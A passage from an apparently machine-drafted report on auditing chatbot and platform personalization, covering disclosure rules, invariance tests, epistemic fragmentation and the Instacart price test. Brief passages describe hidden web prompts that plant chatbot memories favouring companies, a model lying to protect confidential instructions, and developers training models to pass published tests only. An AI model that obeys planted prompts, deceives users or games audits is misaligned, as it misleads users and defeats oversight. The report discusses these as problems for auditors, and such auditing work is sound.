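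A reviewer could, for example, buy 50 housing ads without telling Meta and compare the audiences the ads reached with the totals Meta later supplied for them. With a chatbot, researchers could ask consenting users to enter a question from their own accounts while the developer ran the same question on copies of those accounts. Suppose the live answers named the Republican candidate first 48% of the time and the reruns 56% of the time. If there were enough answers to rule out chance, researchers would know that the reruns didn't reproduce the answers users get, but not whether the cause was error or deceit.

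The questions that an auditor can answer depend on the kind of access:

| Access | A question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless queries through an API | What does the model tell someone it knows nothing about? | The effects of the account and the rest of the product |
| Fake accounts | Does changing a displayed age change the feed? | How the platform treats accounts with years of history |
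| Real users' accounts | Does memory change the answers volunteers get? | Which memory was responsible, and what happens to people who don't volunteer |
| Donated records | What has the chatbot stored about these people? | What it would have said without those memories |
| Company totals checked by a reviewer | Did the company meet an agreed target? | Whether the totals are correct |
| Logs and reruns | Would this user's next answer change under another name? | What the user would have done after a different answer |
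| Randomized experiments on the platform | How does personalization change what millions of people see over months? | Which part of the algorithm caused the change |

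## Publishing the rules of personalization

A developer can make audits easier by publishing how its system is supposed to treat different users. The Princeton researchers had to choose for themselves which effects of ChatGPT's memory to look for. If a developer publishes its rules, an auditor can instead test whether the system follows them.

### Five kinds of disclosure

A developer can disclose five different things about personalization. The table shows what each might look like for Ruth's question about her sore knee:

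| What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| The signals used | The chatbot may use past chats, saved memories and email |
| The rule that links signals to outputs | A remembered injury makes exercise advice more cautious |
| The limits that no user can change | No memory can make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of painkillers |
| The record held on one user | Ruth has entered a marathon and hurt her knee in May |
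| The reason for one answer | The chatbot suggested rest because of the knee injury |

A developer can publish the signals, rules and limits because they are the same for everyone. The record and the reason concern Ruth, so normally only she should see them.

Each kind leaves something out. For example, if Ruth knows only that the chatbot uses her email, she can't tell whether the marathon entry makes the chatbot's advice bolder or more careful.

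### Rules and limits for chatbots

The most explicit rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Users can't change rules at the top two levels, "root" and "system". A "user" rule is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A "guideline" can also be overridden by hints, including the user's history.

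For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises that personalization will "never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Fairness is a root rule and objectivity is a user rule, so both rank above guidelines. ChatGPT may therefore give Ruth short answers if it remembers that she likes them, but if it remembers that she votes for Democrats, it should not slant its account of a tax bill unless she asks it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a change in factual stance should be visible to the user.

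The promise has some qualifications. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead. The public version may also leave out details. And because the Model Spec describes the model and memory is a separate part of the product, OpenAI can change memory without changing the rules.

The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list one revision in December 2025, which added principles for users under 18, and another on August 18, 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to the promise about personalization, but both revisions included smaller edits, so an auditor should record which edition a test used.

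Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Apart from a few fixed prohibitions, it relies more on broad principles and the model's judgment than on ranked rules. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has posted versions of Grok's. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app mostly list harmful outputs to avoid. Google's technical account of Personal Intelligence, discussed earlier, has more on how the chatbot should use personal data.

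### Records and reasons for one user

OpenAI's main memory page lists the signals that ChatGPT may use but gives no rule for choosing among them. OpenAI writes only that ChatGPT "decides which available information is relevant". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, a user reported that the help page named two factors, how recent a topic was and how often the person discussed it. The October 2026 version of the page doesn't mention either. Auditors should keep copies of such pages, because a rule can disappear without announcement.

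OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of the company's 2026 memory system, describes three goals for memory: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and staying current. For instance, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones. An auditor could test this by checking that the answers change. But these goals concern the correct use of memory, so a chatbot could meet all three and still give the vegetarian a slanted summary of a farming bill.

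ChatGPT comes closest to disclosing its record of a user in the memory summary, and its reason for an answer in the list of sources below it, but both are incomplete. According to OpenAI, the list of sources does not appear when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a participant in an audit would also have to send a screenshot of it.

Deleting a memory completely also takes several steps, which complicates the test suggested earlier, in which Ruth deletes one memory and asks her question again. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the detail less often but keeps the source. To remove the marathon completely, she would have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any mention in files or connected apps, then wait for the change to take effect. If ChatGPT's answer stayed the same, that might be because it still had the information.

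Asking the chatbot for its reasons isn't a reliable alternative. OpenAI's models may reason in text that users see only as a summary or not at all. The Model Spec also tells the model to protect confidential instructions, usually by refusing to discuss them but in rare cases by lying.

### Advertising policies

By 2026, OpenAI was showing ads in ChatGPT to people on its Free and Go plans. CJR reported that the ad pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, each ad appears below an answer with the advertiser's name. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18. It identifies these accounts partly with software that predicts a user's age, so predicted age is also a personalization signal, even though the user never entered it.

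OpenAI's descriptions of the other signals vary. It said that in its test it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. On another help page, it says users can see why they got a particular ad and can turn personalization off, after which ads depend on the current chat. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes ads that are based on the current question, rough location and device, and that don't use earlier chats until the user has made a choice. The accounts may differ because they describe different dates or regions.

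OpenAI also states a limit: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." An outsider can test part of this claim, because free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages. An auditor could ask free accounts with and without ads which running shoes to buy, then compare how often the answers recommend an advertiser's shoes. Comparing a free account with a paid one would be less useful, because the two may use different models.

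If OpenAI favored advertisers in everyone's answers, the two groups of accounts would match and the comparison would not detect it. The Model Spec contains a broader commitment not to optimize answers for revenue, but this concerns how OpenAI trains its models, which an auditor can't see by comparing accounts.

Anthropic's policy is simpler. It announced in February 2026 that Claude would have no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

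### Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must give at least "the criteria which are most significant in determining the information suggested" and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. They must also describe any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself.

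This covers the signals and part of the rule. A platform could comply by stating that past viewing matters most because it predicts interest best. It would not have to publish a formula or say whether an older user gets more political posts than a younger one with the same history.

Under Article 38, platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large must also offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behavior. Auditors can use the option without profiling as a comparison, as Morosini and colleagues did with X's Following feed.

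The first designated platforms had to comply from August 2023. Article 27 has applied to other platforms since February 17, 2024, with an exemption for small companies. On October 2, 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps kept returning them to the personalized one. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and keep it in place, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

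The Commission has applied the same articles to shopping sites. Its investigation of Temu, opened in October 2024, covered how the site explains its recommendations and whether it offers an option without profiling. In June 2025, the Commission made commitments by AliExpress binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations.

It is unclear how far these duties apply to chatbots. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with Claude doesn't clearly fit that definition. A chatbot's search feature might count as a search engine, and Article 38 could then apply if the Commission designated it.

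### New York's notice on personalized prices

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set the price that the consumer sees. They must display this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The law has exceptions, including one for ride services that use location only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

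The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the notice was misleading and violated retailers' freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the case on October 8, 2025, ruling that the notice is factual, and the law took effect on November 10. In January 2026, the attorney general wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart to ask about its price tests and its compliance with the law.

Shoppers learn from the notice that a business used personal data, but not which data or whether using it raised the price. Suppose Ruth sees running shoes for $130 and Daniel sees the same shoes for $110, both with the notice. Neither can tell what to change to get a lower price, or whether the unpersonalized price would be $110, $120 or $130.

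A missing notice could still be useful evidence. If accounts with a record of buying expensive shoes consistently get higher prices and no notice, the auditor has a reason to suspect a violation. The auditor would first have to rule out random price tests, which don't require the notice because they don't use personal data. To do that, the auditor could run many accounts with and without that record and see whether prices depend on purchase history.

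### Turning a promise into a test

An auditor can't test a published rule like "We tailor answers to you" because no result would contradict it. If two users get different answers, the developer has tailored them. If they get the same answer, the developer can reply that nothing about the users was relevant.

Suppose the developer publishes an invariance rule, a rule that something must not change when a particular signal changes, such as "Party affiliation never changes a summary of candidates' positions." To test it, the auditor can create a counterfactual pair, two accounts that are alike except that one holds the memory "I'm a Democrat" and the other "I'm a Republican". The summaries in one account should not favor either side more than the summaries in the other do.

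A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the word "never" needs some interpretation. The developer could promise that the average slant of the two sets of summaries will differ by no more than a stated amount, which the auditor can then use as the pass mark.

Some published rules are already close to this form. OpenAI illustrates its fairness rule with two identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem, one by a student called Mike and one by a student called Maria. The model should give both a 5, and giving Maria a 4.5 counts as a violation. But the names belong to students in the request, not to the user, so the example can't show whether ChatGPT marks proofs differently for a user called Ruth than for one called Daniel. Anthropic's public test of political even-handedness, released in November 2025, has a similar limit. It compares 1,350 pairs of requests from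 opposing political viewpoints, but it doesn't vary what Claude remembers about the user.

OpenAI's claim that it trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks is also nearly testable. An auditor could mention a knee injury in 100 accounts, without asking ChatGPT to remember it, and count the accounts in which ChatGPT saves it. But OpenAI doesn't say what failure rate is acceptable, so if ChatGPT saved the injury in five accounts, OpenAI could still say it had trained the model as described.

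The promise that personalization won't override objectivity can be made testable by filling in what OpenAI leaves open:

| Part of the rule | As published | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Personalization in general | A memory that the user supports Democrats or Republicans |
| Request | Anything that calls for objectivity | 50 questions about Senate candidates' positions |
| What must stay the same | Objectivity | Average slant, scored by judges who can't see the memory |
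| Exception | An explicit instruction | The user asks for a partisan answer |
| Pass mark | None | A difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations |

The new rule would read: "Unless a user asks for a partisan answer, a memory of which party they support will change the average slant of ChatGPT's summaries of candidates' positions by less than 0.2 standard deviations."

Because a small audit can easily miss a real difference, the auditor should use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is small. The system passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ, where δ is the tolerance. If the true difference is as large as δ, the system has at most a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance of passing a system with no difference at all, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is about

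n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

With δ = 0.2, the auditor needs about 430 answers per condition. With δ = 0.1, the number rises to about 1,710.

The tolerance can decide the result. In the Princeton audit, turning memory on moved answers toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations before the election. That audit used a different comparison and a wider range of questions, but suppose we applied the same kind of tolerance to it. The reported significance level implies a confidence interval that extends above 0.1 but ends below 0.2, so ChatGPT would pass with a tolerance of 0.2 but not with one of 0.1. The developer should therefore publish the tolerance before the test and explain why differences smaller than that are acceptable.

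OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and has released a set of evaluations designed to cover as many of the rules as possible, with a few examples for each. A few examples per rule can reveal a serious failure but are too few to measure a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

### Why released code wasn't enough

Publishing the source code might seem better than any written rule. Twitter, now X, released much of the code for its recommendations on March 31, 2023. The code and its documentation showed that a model estimated how likely a user was to take each of several actions on a post. The system then multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added the results:

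score = Σ_a m_a P_u(a)

Here P_u(a) is the probability that user u takes action a, and m_a is the multiplier for that action. Twitter published the multipliers, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose Ruth has a 20% chance of liking a post about running and a 1% chance of replying to it. From these two actions alone, the post scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. If she has a 5% chance of liking a post about politics and a 3% chance of replying to it, that post scores 0.025 + 0.405 = 0.43 and ranks higher.

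The disclosure showed that Twitter valued a reply 27 times as much as a like. But outsiders couldn't calculate Ruth's probabilities, because Twitter did not release the model weights, the numbers that the model had learned in training. Two models with the same code but different weights could give her different feeds. Outsiders also lacked the production data, including her past activity and the posts available to show her.

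Without the weights and data, nobody outside Twitter could run the system and compare its output with a real feed. Outsiders also couldn't confirm that the live service used the published code, or that it still did a month later. Readers of the code found labels for posts by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter said it used these only to collect statistics and removed them, but outsiders had no production data to check this claim. In January 2026, X released code for a newer system based on xAI's Grok model, again without the production model's weights.

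X could let an auditor verify such a release without publishing everyone's data. It could give the auditor the weights under a confidentiality agreement, along with the data of a few hundred consenting users. The auditor would run the code and compare its rankings with screenshots of those users' feeds from the same minute. A good match would be evidence that X was using the published code.

### Whether users notice a disclosure

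People often miss disclosures meant to help them. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GenAI Advertising* with 179 people who used a chatbot the researchers had built. Participants got answers without ads, answers with personalized product ads worked into the text, or answers with the same kind of ads and a disclosure. Half of the disclosure group did not notice the ads.

Participants rated answers with unlabeled ads more highly than the other answers. But after learning about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. Some tried to change their privacy settings by asking the chatbot instead of using the controls that came with the disclosure.

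The proportion is uncertain because the groups were small. If about 60 people saw the labeled ads, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The result also may not apply to ChatGPT's ads, which appear below the answer and not inside it. But the result does show that a company can't prove users are informed just by displaying a label. It would also have to test whether people notice the label.

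A published rule can work even if most users never read it, because one journalist or researcher can test an invariance rule and report the result. New York's notice depends more on being read, because its purpose is to warn shoppers before they buy. The attorney general can enforce the notice requirement whether or not shoppers read the notice.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Morosini and colleagues note that platforms treat the design of their algorithms, training data and user logs as proprietary. This is a reasonable argument against publishing all the code and weights, but a much weaker one against publishing an invariance rule, because a competitor who learns that party affiliation doesn't change ChatGPT's summaries learns nothing about how to build ChatGPT.

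The EU's highest court ruled on a similar conflict in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling concerns automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing credit, so it probably wouldn't help Ruth find out why she got a particular answer about socks.

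The other common objection is that people will exploit published rules. If advertisers know that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, they can write posts that provoke replies. That is a good reason to be careful about publishing exact multipliers, but keeping rules secret doesn't prevent manipulation. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed chatbots to remember the companies as trusted sources or to recommend their products first. These companies couldn't exploit a published rule that no memory planted by a website may change a product recommendation, and auditors could test whether chatbots follow it.

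Developers could also train a model to pass a published test without making it follow the rule elsewhere. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the rule and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret until the audit is over. The next audit would need new questions.

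## Whether personalization makes developers' choices harder to contest

Anyone can test a published rule, but first somebody has to suspect that the rule is unfair or that the system breaks it. People often form such suspicions by comparing their experiences. When a newspaper prints a misleading ad, every reader can see it, and one who knows better can complain on behalf of the rest. But if a company shows the ad only to people likely to believe it, those who know better may never see it.

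### Epistemic fragmentation

*Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) names this problem "epistemic fragmentation": each person sees only what a system targets at them and cannot compare it with what others see. This differs from a filter bubble, in which a person sees too narrow a range of views, because someone could see a wide range of ads and still not know which ads their neighbors get.

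Advertising regulators have traditionally waited for complaints, but the people an ad is most likely to harm seldom complain about it. A financial adviser might report an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report one that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. To do so, they have to see the ad and have some idea of who else is seeing it. Online, an advertiser can aim the first ad at people in financial trouble and the second at teenagers, so the adviser and the teacher may not see either one.

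Milano and colleagues sort the harms of advertising into four kinds:

| | Harm from what people see | Harm from what people don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to anyone | An ad that makes a false claim | A public health warning that never arrives |
| Harmful because of the person's situation | A gambling ad aimed at people in poor areas | Job ads that never reach someone looking for work |

Harms in the right-hand column are especially hard to report, because people can't complain about an ad they don't know exists.

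One common response is to give users more explanations and controls, such as a button showing why they got an ad. Milano and colleagues think this will fail, because a woman can't learn from an explanation of one ad that men are getting ads for better-paid jobs. Few people would complain about a sexist car ad if it reached only those who shared its stereotype, though it could still harm women by reinforcing that stereotype. Targeting is also supposed to save people effort, and it won't if they have to watch constantly for manipulation.

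Regulators can instead look for harmful ads themselves. Britain's advertising regulator has used fake profiles of children to see which ads children get. Milano and colleagues object that a monitor has to decide in advance what counts as harmful and which groups to protect, even though public views on both keep changing. To find out which ads people were not shown, the monitor would also need a record of what each kind of user saw, which raises privacy problems, and such monitoring is expensive.

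These objections to monitoring seem too strong. Meta's housing-ad settlement, reached a year after the paper, showed that a reviewer can measure who is not seeing an ad once a regulator has chosen which ads and groups to examine. Monitoring still works poorly for harms that nobody has thought to measure. The paper also relies on examples, so it doesn't show how many complaints targeting has prevented.

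### Lacking the words for a wrong

People who can't compare experiences may also fail to understand what has happened to them. Milano and Prunkl illustrate this in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* with the case of Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood came to understand her experience after talking to Lin Farley, who ran a women's program at Cornell University and had been discussing unwanted sexual advances with the students in her seminar. Those discussions eventually produced the term.

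The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls Wood's situation hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared ideas prevents people from making sense of their own experience. Milano and Prunkl argue that personalized systems can cause this injustice by depriving people of anything like Farley's seminar.

Even when a word exists, people may not realize it applies to them. A woman may know what job discrimination is, but if she sees only ads for low-paid jobs, she may assume everyone sees the same ones. A plausible explanation can also mislead her. An employer may correctly say that she lacks a required qualification, but she can't tell from her own rejection that the requirement mostly excludes women.

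### Five steps to a complaint about voting information

Both papers are mainly about ads and feeds. To apply their argument to chatbots, suppose a developer decides its chatbot should leave out voter registration instructions when its memories of a user suggest that they have voted before. Daniel told the chatbot that he voted in 2024, and he has since moved to another county. When he asks how to vote this year, the chatbot gives him the date and polling hours but doesn't mention that people who move must register again by a deadline, and he misses it. Ruth, who has never voted, gets the full instructions.

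Daniel has good reason to contest the developer's decision. To do so, he would have to notice that his answer was different, compare it with other people's, trace the difference to the decision, find others with the same complaint and get someone to respond to the complaint. How much harder is this than it would be with a uniform chatbot that left out the instructions for everyone?

Daniel can't notice the omission just by reading his own answer, but he couldn't with the uniform chatbot either. The difference is in who else could notice. An election official who asked the uniform chatbot how to vote would see the mistake at once. With the personalized chatbot, the official would probably get the full instructions. Suppose the rule affects 2% of users, since few people tell a chatbot about past votes. If n randomly chosen users ask the question, the chance that at least one of them gets the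 short answer is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

It takes 149 users to bring this chance to 95%, compared with one user of the uniform chatbot. The official could ask 149 times from the same account and never see the problem. So personalization makes the omission much harder for other people to notice, but not impossible.

Some of this isolation would remain without personalization, because users of a chatbot with no memory would still not see each other's answers. Bogen lists the privacy of conversations and the random variation in answers among the reasons outsiders will find chatbots hard to study.

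If Ruth and Daniel do talk, they can compare answers more easily than ads, because they can both type the same question. But they would have to rule out chance and differences in wording, and Daniel might have to show Ruth what the chatbot remembers about him. Asking again with memory off would help. Comparison is harder with personalization but still possible, at least for two people who trust each other.

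Personalization causes Daniel the most trouble when he tries to trace the difference to a decision. If a chatbot leaves out the instructions for everyone, the developer is plainly responsible for fixing it. But Daniel's short answer could come from a memory, his location, a web search or an old request to keep answers brief. The company could truthfully tell him that the chatbot left out the instructions because he had said he voted in 2024. Like the employer's explanation, this is accurate but misleading. It draws attention to what Daniel said and away from the developer's decision to use it this way, and he might conclude that he should have kept his memories up to date. Without a published rule or access to the company's data, an outsider might never be able to correct him.

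Daniel would also struggle to find others with the same complaint. The people who missed the deadline for this reason have little in common except a recent move and an old remark about voting. They don't share a party or ethnic group, so no existing organization speaks for them. Milano and Prunkl note that profiling often sorts people into categories with no ordinary social meaning. They acknowledge that the internet has made it easier than ever to find people with similar experiences, but Daniel would have to know what to search for.

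Personalization hardly affects the last step. The same company runs Ruth's and Daniel's versions of the chatbot, so Daniel knows where to send his complaint. Whether the company has to answer depends mostly on the law. Personalization does let the company reply that Daniel should change his settings.

### Whether personalization leaves less to contest

Contrary to what we have assumed so far, users may have less to complain about in a personalized system than in a uniform one. Suppose a third of users dislike a chatbot's long answers. If the chatbot is personalized, they can ask for short ones instead of having to persuade the developer to change it for everyone, and nobody has to choose one length that suits the whole public.

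Kirk and colleagues develop this idea in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024 under a different title. They propose letting users adapt a model to themselves within two sets of limits, one imposed by law and the other by each company, to avoid training it on the averaged preferences of people who disagree. These limits would be the same for all of a company's users, who could dispute them if the company published them.

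Limits of this kind might not help Daniel. A rule about when to leave out registration instructions looks like a small detail about how to be helpful. It might not break any law or appear in any published policy, so a public debate about the chatbot's limits could easily miss it.

Personal settings also work best for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, like the length of an answer. If Ruth asks for summaries that favor the Democrats and gets them, she has nothing to complain about. But her vote also affects people who would object to the summaries if they saw them. The sexist car ad raises the same problem.

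Settings can also reduce the pressure to improve a default. Suppose 1,000 people dislike a default enough to complain about it, but 900 of them change their settings instead. The company hears from only 100, while the default still applies to millions of people who never open the settings. The 900 do benefit, but the drop in complaints is little evidence of how well the default suits everyone else.

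But unequal effects can also go unnoticed in a uniform system. Milano and Prunkl describe an American health-care algorithm that estimated patients' needs partly from the cost of their care in the past year. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had used less of it than equally ill White patients, and the algorithm rated them as lower risk. The patients didn't know that an algorithm was assessing them. Scientists found the disparity through routine statistical checks on a large hospital's data, and it became public in 2019.

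The algorithm harmed Black patients by applying the same measure to everyone. A chatbot that told every voter to bring a driver's license could similarly mislead people who don't drive. Personalization can prevent some of the harms caused by treating everyone the same. If the chatbot had remembered that Daniel had moved and warned him about the deadline, he would have had nothing to contest.

Milano and Prunkl also accept that fragmentation is sometimes welcome, because it lets people explore an idea without worrying how others will react. Daniel might not want his neighbors to know which candidates he asks about. Anyone trying to make comparison easier also has to protect this privacy.

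### The Instacart price test

A September 2025 test of grocery prices shows how much a group of ordinary users can learn by comparing what they see. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the test, which the think tank ran with two other nonprofits, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. Volunteers chose the same store on Instacart, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time, and sent in screenshots. The researchers repeated this for five stores. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable data.

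The volunteers found more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. At one store in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five different prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. No shopper could have discovered this alone, because each saw only one price.

The item prices were probably randomized, not personalized. Instacart said it had randomly assigned customers to groups by product category and store, and didn't use personal data to set item prices. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or how often they used Instacart. One shopper had the cheapest basket overall but the highest price for peanut butter, which fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers separately for each category.

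These results don't prove that the prices were random. With only 193 people across five stores, the researchers could have missed a small effect of income, for example. They also didn't ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests, which covered three of the five stores. Discounts may not have been random, because Instacart told the researchers that food brands may use behavioral data to decide on discounts and promotions.

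The report's best-known figure, a difference of about $1,200 a year, is weaker than the rest. Whole baskets varied by about 7%. Instacart says a family of four spends $17,424 in a year, and 7% of that is about $1,220. The listed totals suggest the 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. One family would pay $1,220 more than another only if it always got the highest prices while the other always got the lowest. That is very unlikely if the tests were short and random, as Instacart said when it disputed the figure.

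The test nevertheless drew a quick response. The findings came out on December 9, 2025, and within two weeks at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On December 22, Instacart stopped retailers from testing item prices on its platform. It still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts.

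The cause of the differences was harder to establish in public. Some of Instacart's store pages displayed New York's notice that an algorithm had used the shopper's personal data, even though the company said its price tests were random. *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, quotes small print in which Instacart said it used personal information for fees and offered some personalized incentives. A shopper who saw only the notice could easily have concluded that the price of eggs depended on personal data.

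Maryland then banned grocery stores and delivery services from using personal data to set individual prices, in a law that took effect on October 1, 2026. Common Dreams' *Maryland Becomes First US State to Ban Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* reports that the state's governor cited the Instacart investigation. The article also says that Instacart's prices depended on personal data, but the investigation did not find that they did. The ban covers prices based on a consumer's personal data, according to National Law Review's *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026), so it probably wouldn't apply to a truly random price test.

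Federal regulators could use information from companies to check claims about randomization that shoppers can't check from screenshots. In October 2026, the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies, including Uber, Walmart and Delta Air Lines, to document the data and tools they use to set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, explains that the orders are part of a study and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond.

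### The civic model

Milano and colleagues want users to play a part in oversight, as the Instacart volunteers did. In their "civic model", people can see something of what others see and can help to decide what counts as harmful. A regulator would still set rules and enforce them. The paper suggests four ways to move toward this model:

- Regulators could allow targeting only by broad categories, or require some noise so that an ad also reaches people outside the target group.
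- They could set quotas, so that part of what each person sees is untargeted.
- They could ban targeted advertising.
- Researchers and the public could use technology to rebuild a shared forum, for example by pooling records of what different people see.

Milano and colleagues say that none of these measures would be enough alone. Broad categories and noise protect privacy more than they help people compare the ads they see, unless people can also tell who else is seeing an ad. A ban on targeted ads would not restore a shared context if the articles and videos around the ads were still personalized.

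Adding noise would work badly for a chatbot. Suppose the developer also gave the short answer to a random 5% of the users whom the rule didn't affect. The share of users who saw it would rise from 2% to 6.9%, and it would take 42 random testers instead of 149 to have a 95% chance of finding it. But thousands of first-time voters might get deliberately incomplete instructions, and someone could lose their vote as a result, whereas an unwanted shoe ad does little harm.

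A quota could work better if it applied to particular subjects. A developer could give everyone in a state the same official voting instructions and allow personalization only to add to them. Daniel would then have seen the deadline, and an election official could have checked the shared part of the answer from any account. But people who didn't need the instructions would get longer answers.

### Seeing what other people see

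The fourth proposal depends on access to what a system shows people. *Seeing What Others Are Seeing* (Leerssen, 2023), a dissertation on social media law, calls this kind of access "observability". Observability means that outsiders can watch what the system does over time and ask their own questions about it. Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann introduced the term as an alternative to the usual demand that companies explain their algorithms. A feed's content depends on how millions of people use it as well as on its code, so even a good explanation of the code leaves much unexplained.

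Public archives are one way to provide this. Several platforms publish databases of the ads they have carried, and Leerssen notes that journalists and academics use them despite errors and omissions. CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that Meta closed in 2024, showed how much attention public posts received. To protect privacy, it covered only public pages and some influential users. Leerssen points out that a tool open to more people generally has to contain less sensitive data.

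The trade-off is worse for chatbots, since almost none of their conversations are public. A developer could instead publish an archive of its chatbot's answers to invented users. If each of 40 invented users asked the same 50 questions about voting every week, the archive would grow by 2,000 answers a week, and election officials could search them for mistakes. The archive would reveal Daniel's problem only if one of the invented users had mentioned voting before. The developer would also know which users were invented and could treat them differently.

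A chatbot could also show users what other people would get. The buttons that turn off personalization for a single answer already let users compare their answer with the standard one, but Daniel would have to think of pressing one. The chatbot could instead tell him when his answer left out something that the standard answer included, with a line such as "This answer omits registration instructions." He would then notice the omission in time to register, and the chatbot wouldn't need anyone else's data.

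Neither tool shows which groups get worse answers. For this, Milano and colleagues point to a proposal by Wachter, a co-author, that companies regularly publish statistics on how outcomes differ between groups. Among otherwise similar users, the statistic compares a group's share of those with a bad outcome to its share of those with a good one. Suppose renters made up 50% of the past voters who didn't get the deadline and 30% of those who did. This 20-point gap would suggest that the rule disadvantaged renters in particular, even though the developer never considered who rents.

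Companies could get these statistics wrong, so outsiders would also want their own data. The Markup, a news organization, designed its Citizen Browser project to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that would record what platforms showed them. A similar standing panel could ask chatbots the same questions every month and detect changes that a single audit would miss. If a rule affected 2% of users, a panel of 2,000 would include about 40 of them.

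A panel needs some protection from the companies it studies. Bogen recounts that Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers in 2021 while they were studying personalized ads and misinformation. Facebook said the research violated users' privacy, but the researchers, hundreds of their peers and regulators disputed this.

Leerssen also warns against using data access only to check whether companies obey existing rules. A regulator who checked only for false statements about voting would find none in Daniel's answer. A journalist or a voters' group with the same data might ask a question the rulemakers hadn't anticipated, such as who isn't hearing about the deadline.

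### Complaining as a group

Companies don't have to change a pattern just because someone finds it, and one person's loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit. The shopper who saw the highest price for eggs would have paid 80 cents more than the one who saw the lowest. Shoppers can't sue under Maryland's law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Companies also get 45 days to correct a violation before they face a penalty. A federal bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in July 2025 would ban prices based on people's personal data. The FTC would enforce the ban, and people could also sue.

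Milano and colleagues mention group rights as another way to hold platforms to account. An organization that can act for many people doesn't need any one of them to have suffered a large loss. Bits of Freedom took this approach in its Dutch case against Meta over the choice of feeds.

A shared place to send complaints could also help people who don't know what went wrong. Daniel might report only that a chatbot's voting advice had made him miss a deadline. That report alone would look like an ordinary chatbot error. If a regulator received 300 similar reports, it could ask the developer to look for what those users' saved memories had in common, and the developer would find that all the users had mentioned voting before. Daniel could then contest the rule without having to discover it himself.
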